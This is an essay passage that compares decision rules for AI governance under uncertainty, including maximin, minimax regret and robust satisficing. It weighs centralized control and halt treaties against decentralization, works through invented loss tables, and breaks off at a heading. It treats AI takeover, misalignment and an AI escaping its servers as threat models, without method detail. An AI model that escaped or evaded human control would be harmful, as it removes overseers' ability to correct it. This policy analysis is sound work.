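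This argument is serious, but the alternative it considers is a race between a few companies rather than the wide distribution of AI that opponents of centralization want. The draft treaty's safeguards are also weakest against its most powerful members. Countries could respond to a suspected superintelligence project by sabotaging it, seizing chips or, as a last resort, launching military strikes, though not to change a regime or annex territory. An Executive Council would review each action. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. Together they could amend the treaty without any other country's consent.

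The treaty has no end date. A conference would review it every three years, but any amendment would need consensus on the Council, which Scher and colleagues see as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. They say the halt might last decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include an alignment field with a several-year record of solving problems and strong controls on misuse, but the details remain open. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face military action if it then pursued superintelligence.

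These terms make sense if one defection could kill everyone. They are much harder to accept for someone who fears that the coalition might become oppressive, because a country could leave only by giving up the hardware it would need to compete with the countries that stayed.

Scher and colleagues supplement maximin by considering probability as well as severity, arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They also consider extreme concentrations of power the lesser danger, because humanity could probably survive them, whereas AI capable of permanently disempowering people would plausibly lead to extinction.

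### Permanent tyranny as the worst case

The economist Bryan Caplan disputed that kind of ranking in a 2008 chapter on the risk of stable totalitarianism, or total state control that lasts indefinitely, which he suggested might be worse than extinction. He argued that past totalitarian regimes softened partly because old leaders died and their successors lost faith in the system, and partly because their people could see that life was better abroad. Technology might let a regime prevent dissent among its future leaders, and people under a totalitarian world government would have no foreign countries to compare it with. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

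Caplan also feared that people would create a world government to prevent some other catastrophe. On this view, the global policing in Bostrom's argument and the two-power council in the MIRI draft could lead to the worst outcome. Caplan admitted that his 5% is a guess, and his historical evidence comes from a few regimes. But he made the case for irreversibility well before there was AI that might replace soldiers and officials.

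Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, makes a more practical case against central control in *All Watched Over* (2026). He worries that concentration of power could be the default, since more intelligence takes more computing power, data and electricity, which only a few organisations can afford. He therefore agrees with Scher and colleagues about much of the danger, but he rejects the conclusion that a government, a safety-conscious company or a well-aligned AI should take charge. He argues that no party "should have a monopoly on intelligence", not even a benevolent AI, because a model's good character cannot replace a democratic process.

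Barak's historical examples are the McCarthy period in the 1950s and the surveillance by the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden exposed. The Soviet spies and terrorist organisations were real, but Barak believes in hindsight that the loss of freedom was not worth it. The examples support his claim that a real threat can still produce an excessive response. They are less helpful on the worst case, because American institutions survived both episodes and people could judge them afterwards, which would be impossible after extinction or under a permanent tyranny.

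Barak does not strictly reason from the worst case either. He accepts that AI poses real risks, wants investment in safeguards, and asks for evidence about both the risks and how well the safeguards work. His objection to seeking perfect safety against every risk, real or imagined, would count against a maximin argument based on tyranny as well as one based on extinction.

The sharpest disagreement is about what happens after a period of central control. Scher and colleagues think a halt would give people time to build better institutions before anyone creates superintelligence. Barak doubts that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future, and compares the attempt to bloody revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. Neither gives much evidence on how often concentrated powers disperse after an emergency.

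### Which worst case counts

Maximin cannot settle this dispute, because applying it requires first judging which worst outcome is worse. Multiplying the abuse column by a weight shows how much the result depends on that judgment.

| Weight on the abuse column | Worst loss if centralizing | Worst loss if decentralizing | Worst loss under the bounded measure | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
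| One (the original table) | 70 | 100 | 85 | Centralize |
| Two | 120 | 100 | 85 | Bounded measure |
| Five | 300 | 100 | 125 | Decentralize |

As the weight rises, the choice changes from centralizing to the bounded measure at about 1.4, and then to decentralizing at 4. (Losses can exceed 100 here because the weights stretch the original scale.) Someone who agrees with Caplan that permanent tyranny may be worse than extinction could therefore use the same rule to reject the policy it recommends to Scher and colleagues. Giving up on probabilities makes it even more important to compare a human takeover with an AI takeover.

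The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a related objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every serious risk also forbids the precautions. A regulator that delays a new medicine to avoid side effects may leave patients to die of the disease. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on whichever danger comes to mind most easily.

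His objection applies well to AI control measures. Shutdown powers guard against misalignment but increase the risk of abuse of power, and open model weights do the reverse. If the precautionary principle forbids anything that might lead to catastrophe, it forbids both measures, as well as doing nothing. Maximin at least gives an answer, because it selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

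Sunstein sees a limited place for worst-case thinking. He supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also weigh the costs and new risks of those precautions. This advice is sensible when a precaution has ordinary costs, such as slower growth, but it gives less guidance when the precaution risks causing another disaster.

### Worst-case rules for a developer who knows more than the regulator

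Worst-case reasoning can be more precise when the problem is narrower. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an economics paper, considers a regulator who does not know what a developer will learn about a new technology, which is either beneficial or harmful. The regulator and the developer start with the same estimate of which is more likely. The developer learns more in private as it develops the technology, and decides when to stop. It always wants at least as much development as the regulator would want on the same evidence, perhaps because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm. Nobody can undo development.

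The regulator sets a tax that can depend on the level of development. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the tax that gives the regulator the highest guaranteed expected payoff, whatever the developer might learn. As in Wald's approach, they evaluate each tax under the pattern of discoveries that hurts the regulator most.

The danger is greatest when the developer is only slightly optimistic. Suppose the developer gains 1 from each unit of development if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. In the harmful case, society suffers an additional loss that grows with the square of the amount of development. A developer who becomes 51% confident that the technology is beneficial will keep developing it indefinitely, because each unit has a small expected profit, while the expected harm to society grows without limit.

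The best guarantee comes from a fixed fee combined with a hard quota, a level of development that the developer may not exceed. To continue the example with invented numbers, let both sides start out 60% confident that the technology is beneficial, and let the extra social loss be 0.1 times the square of the development level l. The expected payoffs before anyone learns more are:

- Developer: 0.6l − 0.4l = 0.2l
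- Regulator, before the fee: 0.2l − 0.4 × 0.1l² = 0.2l − 0.04l²

The quota is l = 5, which maximizes the sum 0.4l − 0.04l². The fee equals the developer's expected gain at that level, 0.2 × 5 = 1. Before the fee, the regulator's expected payoff is 1 − 1 = 0, so the fee raises its guarantee to 1.

The guarantee holds whatever the developer learns. A developer that expects to learn nothing is barely willing to pay the fee, and the chance of learning something can only make it more willing. Because the fee doesn't rise with further development, it gives the developer no reason to avoid bad news or stop too soon. If the developer stops before reaching the quota, it has become pessimistic enough that the more cautious regulator would also want to stop. The quota limits how far an optimistic developer can go. Learning nothing is therefore the worst case under this rule, and no other rule could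 guarantee more, because the developer might learn nothing under any rule.

The regulator cannot tell a developer who has discovered that the technology is safe from one who is optimistic on weak evidence, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no tax schedule can reliably separate them in the worst case. The quota therefore applies to both, though it may seem too strict for the first. The regulator can still adjust the quota as it learns more itself.

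Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend the problem to decisions made over time. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up or by waiting to see its effects, and waiting leaves them free to stop later. In this setting, the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer may scale the technology in each period and changes with what the regulator knows. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The developer may know more and go more slowly, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that allowing this never leaves the regulator worse off in expectation than running the technology directly.

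The speed limit also protects the regulator against uncertainty about the developer's preferences, as long as the developer is more willing than society to gamble on large gains. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule with both guarantees that the regulator would never have reason to replace with one that is better in some cases and worse in none. The regulator can therefore keep to it without committing to it in advance.

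Both results apply maximin only to what the developer might learn or want. The regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful, 40% in the worked example. A regulator who applied maximin to that question too would assume harm and ban the technology. Because the quotas and speed limits depend on the probability of harm, parties who disagree about it would set different ones, even if they all accepted the mathematics.

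The models also leave out abuse of oversight. In the 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator's preferences are those of wider society. The 2024 proof guarantees the regulator's payoff, whatever the regulator values. An official who wanted to protect a favoured company could use the same mathematics to find the best quota for that purpose, and the guarantee would then apply to the official's payoff rather than the public's. The assumption that the developer wants more development than the regulator does could also be wrong, for instance if a government pushed a cautious company to go faster in a race with another country.

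The results therefore help the legislature in the invented example only with the misalignment column. They show how to limit a developer once there is a trustworthy regulator, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. Their adaptive limit also leaves more room for abuse than a quota fixed in advance, which gives officials little discretion. The adaptive limit depends on what the regulator believes at the time, and outsiders may be unable to check that, as in the government's dispute with Anthropic.

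## Minimising the largest regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Like maximin, it needs no probabilities, but maximin takes no account of regret.

Let L(a, s) be the loss from option a in case s. Then:

- Regret: R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any option has in case s
- Rule: pick the option a whose largest R(a, s), across all the cases, is smallest

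If misalignment is the real danger, centralizing is the best option, with a loss of 70. Subtracting 70 from each loss in that column gives regrets of 0, 30 and 15. If abuse is the real danger, decentralizing is best, with a loss of 10. Subtracting 10 from each loss in that column gives regrets of 50, 0 and 15.

| Option | Regret if misalignment is the real danger | Regret if abuse is the real danger | Largest regret |
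|---|---|---|---|
| Centralize | 70 − 70 = 0 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 50 |
| Decentralize | 100 − 70 = 30 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 30 |
| Bounded measure | 85 − 70 = 15 | 25 − 10 = 15 | 15 |

Minimax regret therefore picks the bounded measure, which is never the best option but is never more than 15 points from it.

The result differs from maximin's because regret counts only the harm that a different choice would have avoided. If misalignment is the real danger, even the best option has a loss of 70, so minimax regret ignores those 70 points. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe what can go wrong when a rule counts unavoidable losses. Suppose an AI takeover would be almost equally bad whatever the government did, with losses of 98 for centralizing, 100 for decentralizing and 99 for the bounded measure. Maximin would still centralize, which lowers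 the loss by 2 points if misalignment is the real danger but could raise it by 50 if abuse of power is. Minimax regret would decentralize, with a largest regret of 2.

Someone who had probabilities would make the same choice whether they used regret or loss. Calculating regret means subtracting the same number from every loss in a column. This doesn't change which option has the lowest expected loss, so minimising expected regret gives the same break-even points as before, 0.5 and 0.7.

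The rule still requires a judgment about how bad a human takeover is compared with an AI takeover. If we multiply the abuse column by a weight, the rule picks the bounded measure only for weights between 0.3 and 2. Below 0.3 it picks centralizing, and above 2 it picks decentralizing. Someone who thinks abuse is only a tenth as bad as the table assumes would centralize under this rule too.

### The case for the rule in public policy

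The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises "incredible certitude", his term for making exact predictions from assumptions that nobody can support. In one common form, rival experts start from different assumptions and make contradictory predictions with equal confidence. Much of the argument over AI control is like this, and a planner who accepts either side's theory looks at only one column of the table. Manski thinks researchers should instead give planners every theory that the evidence and credible assumptions allow. He thinks planners can then choose reasonably without deciding which theory is true.

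He recommends minimax regret partly because it treats both kinds of mistake alike. Medical researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, but a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better, regardless of how much patients lose from each mistake. In a medical trial, the regret of a decision procedure is the chance that it leads to the wrong treatment multiplied by the harm from that mistake, whichever treatment is wrong. Under minimax regret, neither supporters nor opponents of restricting AI bear the burden of proof. A legislature that demands proof of danger before it restricts AI has the same bias as the medical convention, and one that demands proof of safety before it permits AI has the opposite bias.

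Anderson and Zachary mention another attraction for governments. Public decisions can make or ruin particular firms, so officials want a clear procedure that protects them from accusations of favouritism. With this rule, they don't have to defend a probability that they may have chosen to suit a friend. The rule would be useful in a dispute like the one between the US government and Anthropic. Officials would still have discretion, though, because somebody has to decide which options and cases go into the table and estimate the losses.

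*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of research on policy choice, interprets the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for failing to choose the best policy. This makes sense for a company that loses a year's revenue to a mistaken shutdown, but much less sense for extinction or a permanent dictatorship, after which nobody could claim compensation.

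Manski says that when each option does better than the others in some case, a planner can call a choice reasonable but not the best, whether the planner used minimax regret, maximin or minimising expected loss. His argument gives a legislature a reason to consider minimax regret, but it doesn't show that preferring maximin is a mistake.

### Dividing the choice

So far the government has had to pick one option for everyone. Manski shows that minimax regret gives a different answer when a planner can divide a population between two treatments. If doctors don't know which of two drugs is better, giving some patients one drug and the rest the other guarantees that some will get the worse drug, but it makes the largest possible mistake smaller than if everyone got the same drug.

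To apply this to the invented example, leave out the bounded measure for a moment and let the government centralize a share x of AI development and decentralize the rest. If misalignment is the real danger, the decentralized share causes a regret of 30(1 − x). If abuse is the real danger, the centralized share causes a regret of 50x. Raising x reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

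- 30(1 − x) = 50x
- x = 30/80 = 0.375
- Largest regret = 50 × 0.375 = 18.75

Centralizing 37.5% of development and decentralizing the rest therefore reduces the largest regret to 18.75, compared with 30 for the best undivided choice. Manski's earlier paper *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a general formula for this figure, the product of the two possible regrets divided by their sum (30 × 50 / 80 = 18.75). Maximin would not divide development, because every project left outside central control increases the loss in the misalignment case.

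The bounded measure's largest regret is 15, which is still lower than the divided policy's. Combining the bounded measure with either of the other options would raise the regret in one of the columns above 15.

This calculation assumes that each part of the population is affected only by its own treatment. This is reasonable for most drugs, because one patient's pill does not harm other patients. It is also reasonable for some AI policies. If one state required licences for AI in hiring and its neighbour did not, a bad rule would mostly hurt the people living under it.

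The assumption fails for AI that could escape human control, because a single leaked model could cause a catastrophe. If the government centralizes 37.5% of development and one of the remaining developers releases a dangerous model, the loss in the misalignment case is the full 100, the same as if the government had decentralized everything. The regret is then 30 instead of 18.75. The centralized share still creates a regret of 18.75 in the abuse case, so the divided policy is worse than decentralizing everything. Chip tracking has a similar problem, because developers can avoid a register that covers a third of the chips by using the others.

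A lottery would not solve the problem either. A government could centralize everything with 37.5% probability and decentralize everything otherwise, for an expected regret of 18.75 in both cases. But after the draw it would be fully committed to one policy and could face a regret of 50 or 30.

Dividing AI by capability is more promising than dividing it by developer. A government could leave weaker models open and control only the most powerful, so that a leak from the open part would do limited damage. However, it would have to keep moving the boundary as algorithms improved, and might move it too late.

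### How an option nobody would choose can change the result

The main objection to minimax regret is that the government's choice can depend on options it rejects. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed it in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957).

Suppose someone adds a global halt to AI development, enforced by surveillance, to the list of options. Its loss is 100 if abuse of power is the real danger, but 30 if misalignment is, compared with 70 for centralizing. The other options' losses stay the same, but their regrets change because the smallest loss in the misalignment column is now 30.

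| Option | Regret if misalignment is the real danger | Regret if abuse is the real danger | Largest regret | Largest regret before the halt was an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralize | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Decentralize | 70 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Bounded measure | 55 | 15 | 55 | 15 |
| Global halt | 0 | 90 | 90 | – |

The halt has the largest regret, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it. But the rule now picks centralizing instead of the bounded measure, although neither has become better or worse.

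The result also depends on the estimated loss from the halt in the misalignment case. If that estimate were 40 instead of 30, the bounded measure would have a largest regret of 45 and would beat centralizing, which has 50. The choice changes when the estimate falls below 35. Two ministers who agree about every other option could therefore choose different policies because they disagree slightly about the halt, even though both reject it.

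Even the original choice of the bounded measure depended on which options were listed. If the legislature had already ruled out centralizing, the smallest loss in the misalignment column would have been 85. Decentralizing and the bounded measure would then both have had a largest regret of 15, so the rule would have ranked them equally.

This dependence gives people a way to manipulate the decision. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one case, someone can always make it win by adding a suitably designed option. In the invented example, supporters of centralizing could do this by getting the halt onto the list, but no added option with losses between 0 and 100 would make decentralizing win. With three or more cases, comparing options two at a time can also produce a cycle, in which the rule ranks Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z.

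### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the rule can reply that the halt is not irrelevant, because with it available the government could have avoided 40 of the 70 points of harm that centralizing leaves in the misalignment case, and regret is meant to measure avoidable harm. Adding an option that reveals no further avoidable harm would not change the choice. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is therefore immune to decoys, options that are worse than an existing one and serve only to make it look good. For example, adding a halt with a loss of 100 in both columns would not change the choice.

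According to Anderson and Zachary, *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) gives eight principles of rational choice that only minimax regret satisfies in full. They include two weaker versions of independence from rejected options, but not the full principle. Under the first, adding an option cannot change the choice among the others if no option's outcome depends on which case is real. Under the second, it cannot do so if, in every case, some existing option is at least as good. Neither version prevents the global halt from changing the choice among the other options, because outcomes depend on which danger is real and the halt is strictly the best option against misalignment.

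Stoye uses violations of independence to identify people who regard the odds as unknown, because someone who acts on definite probabilities has no reason to change their choice when an option they would reject is added. This explains why the violations occur, but a legislature may still find them unacceptable.

Every rule in this dispute has a drawback. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule ranks three or more options by their regrets, responds smoothly to changes in regret, and is fully independent of rejected options, it must be equivalent to minimising expected loss with some set of probabilities. Maximin needs no probabilities, and its ranking of two options does not depend on which others are available, but it violates the principle that combining each of two options with the same third option in a lottery should not reverse the preference between them.

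A more practical reply is to limit which options count. One legislature cannot impose a global halt, because China and other countries would have to agree. If the list contains only what the legislature can enact, the halt is excluded and the rule again selects the bounded measure. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't settle much when people disagree about what is feasible. The researchers who drafted the treaty against superintelligence believe that the great powers could agree to a halt. A legislature could also exclude options whose worst outcome it considers intolerable, but it would have to set a threshold before applying the rule. Any threshold that excluded the halt would also exclude decentralizing, which has the same worst loss.

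Luce and Raiffa pointed out that a new option can carry information. In their example, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon instead of steak, then switches to steak when he hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, because he now thinks the chef is good enough to cook one. Similarly, a workable treaty for a global halt might show that rival powers can inspect each other's data centres, which would be a reason to reconsider the other options. But then the estimated losses for those options should change too. In the invented example they stay the same, so this reply does not help.

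Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option with the median option instead of the best one, which makes the result less sensitive to adding an extreme option. With the halt on the list, the median losses are 77.5 in the misalignment column and 42.5 in the abuse column. The bounded measure's loss is at most 7.5 points above the median, compared with 17.5 for centralizing and 22.5 for decentralizing, so the rule chooses it with or without the halt. The median is harder to manipulate, but someone could still move it by adding several options.

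They also describe a compromise in which the parties agree on a range of probabilities even though they cannot agree on one. The government then looks for the option whose expected regret is smallest under the least favourable probability in the range. For the probability that misalignment is the real danger, the expert survey discussed earlier gave a range of roughly 0.41 to 0.58. With the halt on the list, the largest expected regrets are:

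- Centralize: 45.9
- Decentralize: 40.6
- Bounded measure: 38.2
- Global halt: 53.1

The rule again selects the bounded measure. This repair seems the most useful for AI policy, because people who cannot agree on a probability can sometimes agree that certain values are absurd. However, it gives up the rule's original advantage of needing no probabilities.

### Electricity and climate policy

British electricity planners have used minimax regret for years to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. They have to balance the risk of blackouts against the cost of excess capacity. In 2015 they considered 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20, valuing undelivered electricity at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. Minimax regret gave a target of 47.8 gigawatts.

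Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined this figure. Changing the other 17 would not have affected the target unless one of them became more extreme than those two. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts expressed concern about how extreme the deciding scenarios were. The planners had avoided arguing about probabilities, but they had to argue about which unlikely scenarios to include, and that may be no easier.

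*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule on a much larger scale, to the question of how fast the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions when economists disagree about the right model. The study combines five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. This gives 100 model structures, to which the study assigns no probabilities.

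For each structure, Rennels and colleagues calculated the path of emission cuts that would be best if that structure were correct. They then tested each of the 100 policies in all 100 structures. A policy's regret in a given structure was the difference between its result and that of the policy designed for that structure. They ranked the policies by their largest regret.

The winning policy reaches net-zero emissions by 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. About 80% of the candidates reach net zero later, and 30% do not reach it until after 2100. Under the winning policy, warming peaks at an average of 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels and does not exceed 2.6°C in any structure. Across all the combinations, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C.

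Fast emissions cuts minimise the largest regret because emitting too much carbon is much worse than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases come mainly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

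Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that is best on average if all 100 structures are equally likely. It reaches zero emissions almost thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy, and they attribute the difference to the change in decision rule. Another of their results weakens this explanation. When they ranked the same 100 candidates by average regret, the best one also reached zero emissions in 2050. Minimising average regret with equal weights is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare, so the two methods should agree if they choose from the same list. But the later policy was not among the 100 candidates. Much of the gap may therefore come from which policies were available rather than from aversion to regret.

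Rennels and colleagues acknowledge other limitations of the study. The policies don't change as people learn more, and both versions of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same family of models. If cuts turned out to be much more expensive than either version allows, cutting too fast would cause more regret than the study found.

No published study appears to have applied minimax regret to AI governance. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) comes closest, but it explains the rule and applies it only to prediction and treatment choice with missing data. A study of AI control measures would be harder than the climate study because no comparable models exist for calculating the losses, so experts would have to estimate every entry in the table. The table would also need more than two columns, to separate the mild and severe forms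 of each danger. As in the British electricity plan, a few extreme cases would probably determine the result, and each side would have a strong incentive to get its own worst case included.

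## Choosing measures that hold up under either assumption

A legislature can ask how wrong its assumptions could be before a measure led to an unacceptable result, instead of asking how likely each danger is. The more error a measure can tolerate, the more robust it is. This approach is usually combined with satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls the combination "robust satisficing", which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

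### Testing a policy until it fails

Robust decision making is a procedure for finding such options, usually with a computer model. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed it around 2000, and Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend it when the future is too hard to predict for conventional analysis. It has four steps, which the participants repeat as often as they need to:

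1. The parties propose a policy and list their goals and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run the policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures where the policy meets its goals from those where it fails.
4. The parties amend the policy to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again.

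*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes an early application. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. They modelled a varied population of energy users and selected 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the much larger set that the evidence allowed. They then varied the five assumptions that mattered most and compared a tax, a subsidy and a mixture of both. The mixture could beat the tax alone if users' preferences differed and either the technologies had increasing returns to scale or users learned about them by adopting them. The last step in such an analysis is to search the full set of assumptions for counterexamples to the advice.

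The procedure differs mainly in its repair step from the rules in earlier sections, which are for choosing from a fixed list. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood defences, where a first round of tests might lead to an arrangement of walls that nobody had considered.

Analysts still have to define success in each future. Researchers who use the method often require small regret, but then an option nobody would choose can again change the result. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against defining "good enough" by regret. The alternative is to set a fixed limit on the loss itself.

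### How the limit decides the choice

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory uses a limit of this kind. The decision-maker starts with a best estimate and calculates, for each option, how large the error in that estimate can be before the outcome breaches the limit. The most robust option is the one that tolerates the largest error.

In the invented example, the uncertain quantity is p, the probability that misalignment is the real danger. The expected losses are 60 + 10p for centralizing, 10 + 90p for decentralizing and 25 + 60p for the bounded measure. All three rise with p, so each option stays within a given limit on expected loss up to some value of p and exceeds it above that value.

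| Limit on expected loss | Centralize passes for | Decentralize passes for | Bounded measure passes for | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no value of p | p up to 0.44 | p up to 0.42 | Decentralize |
| 62 | p up to 0.20 | p up to 0.58 | p up to 0.62 | Bounded measure |
| 70 | every value of p | p up to 0.67 | p up to 0.75 | Centralize |

Decentralizing is the most robust option for limits below 55, the bounded measure for limits between 55 and 67, and centralizing for limits above 67. A government that demands a good result sets a low limit and therefore decentralizes, while one that accepts a bad result in exchange for certainty sets a high limit and centralizes. Either choice can be called robust, so a minister who describes a policy that way tells the public very little unless they also name the limit.

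A best estimate of p shows how much room for error is left. The expert survey discussed earlier gave about 0.49. With a limit of 62, the bounded measure still passes if p is up to about 0.13 higher than the estimate, compared with 0.09 for decentralizing. With a limit of 50, no option passes even if the estimate is exactly right. The government would then have to accept a higher limit or find a better option.

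Suppose the government tries to improve the bounded measure. Tests show that the measure fails mainly when the officials who share the shutdown power cannot agree in time, so the government lets any one of them order a brief halt. This reduces the loss from 85 to 75 if misalignment is the real danger, but raises it from 25 to 30 if abuse is, because each official can now misuse the halt alone. The expected loss becomes 30 + 45p, which stays within the limit of 62 up to p = 0.71 instead of 0.62. These numbers are invented too, but the example shows how a government could accept a little more of one danger to make a measure more robust against the other.

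### Whether the probabilities come back in

Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether robust satisficing does without probabilities. Robust satisficing is appealing because a policy that looks best on someone's best guess may be disastrous on other estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out. But to say that a policy succeeds in "most" futures, an analyst has to count or weigh the futures, which looks much like assigning them probabilities. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in their classic 1972 paper on robustness in planning that their measure was equivalent to treating every outcome as equally likely and valuing each one as simply acceptable or not. Mogensen and Thorstad take this worry seriously but think it may be answerable.

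In the invented example, counting the values of p at which each measure passes causes no problem. With a limit of 62, the bounded measure passes at every value where either of the others does, and at some where they don't, so it ranks first however anyone weighs the values. But choosing a limit can have the same effect as choosing a probability. The measure that passes over the widest range of p at a limit of 62 also has the lowest expected loss at p = 0.62, and the same is true of a limit of 50 and p = 0.44. Two ministers who couldn't agree on p may end up having the same argument about the limit. A real decision also has many uncertainties. One measure might fail if a rival country speeds up and another if the courts are weak, and an analyst can't compare them without deciding how much each kind of failure matters.

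Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust option should only have to be "good enough". In 1966, Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is *best* under the largest share of possible probabilities. In the invented example, decentralizing is best for 50% of the values of p, centralizing for 30% and the bounded measure for 20%, so Starr's rule favors decentralizing.

They defend robust satisficing by comparing it to voting. If we treat each probability as a voter, Starr's rule resembles an election in which everyone names one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Supporters of approval voting say it helps candidates whom many people can accept but few rank first, and the bounded measure fits that description well. The bounded measure gets the most approvals with a limit of 62, but decentralizing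 still wins with a limit of 50.

There is little evidence that the method leads to better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that its tools are recent, while the policies in question play out over decades. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem reasonable.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a version of this reasoning to AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that may change society as much as electricity did but will do so over decades and under human control. Others expect a superintelligence that could escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle this disagreement, so they ask what governments should do while it lasts.

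They argue that compromise is unlikely to work, because defending against one set of risks can make the other worse. A policy halfway between restricting AI and opening it up could leave a country partly exposed to both. They therefore want policies that people with very different values can accept and that remain "helpful, or at least not harmful" if the main assumptions behind them are wrong.

They therefore turn to resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort resilience policies into four groups and call the first three "no regret".

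| Group | Examples | Narayanan and Kapoor's view if AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of society as a whole | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Capacity for defence and policymaking | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government | Still helps |
| Specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
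| Spreading AI and its regulation | Open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | Might make AI harder to control |

The fourth group of measures fails Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, because it could do harm if they are wrong about superintelligence. They still recommend it, cautiously, and say governments should prepare to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Changing course is easier for some of these measures than for open release, since a government can later merge several regulators into one but cannot recall an open model. On open release, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely more on their own view of AI than on robustness.

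### Their case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through developer licences, export controls on chips or a ban on open model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it impractical because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Criminals can ignore licences, and monitoring would have to become more and more intrusive as training required less computing power.

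Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting access to AI models makes society more fragile. If many products depend on the same few models, one flaw can expose them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone steals the model weights, a country that relied on restricting access may have neglected its other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would put those defences where attacks take effect. Email filters and browser protections stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and controls on dangerous biological materials likewise work whether or not an attacker used AI.

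Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable capabilities justify "extraordinary" government action. In their account, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of harms that haven't happened, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

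They expect such interventions to escalate. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to move on to licensing releases and restricting open models. Supporters of extraordinary measures should therefore say in advance where they would stop.

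Kapoor and Narayanan's historical examples are mixed. Courts and officials eventually rolled back American restrictions on encryption software, which became the basis of online commerce. But the surveillance powers that developed in response to dynamite terrorism became an accepted part of government. They also admit that resilience has a practical weakness, because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government has been bad at, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

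The 2026 essay is mostly about misuse by criminals and hostile states, and its second criterion doesn't apply well to misalignment. If a company's system escapes from its own servers, a restriction on the company applies to the party responsible.

### The AI Futures reply

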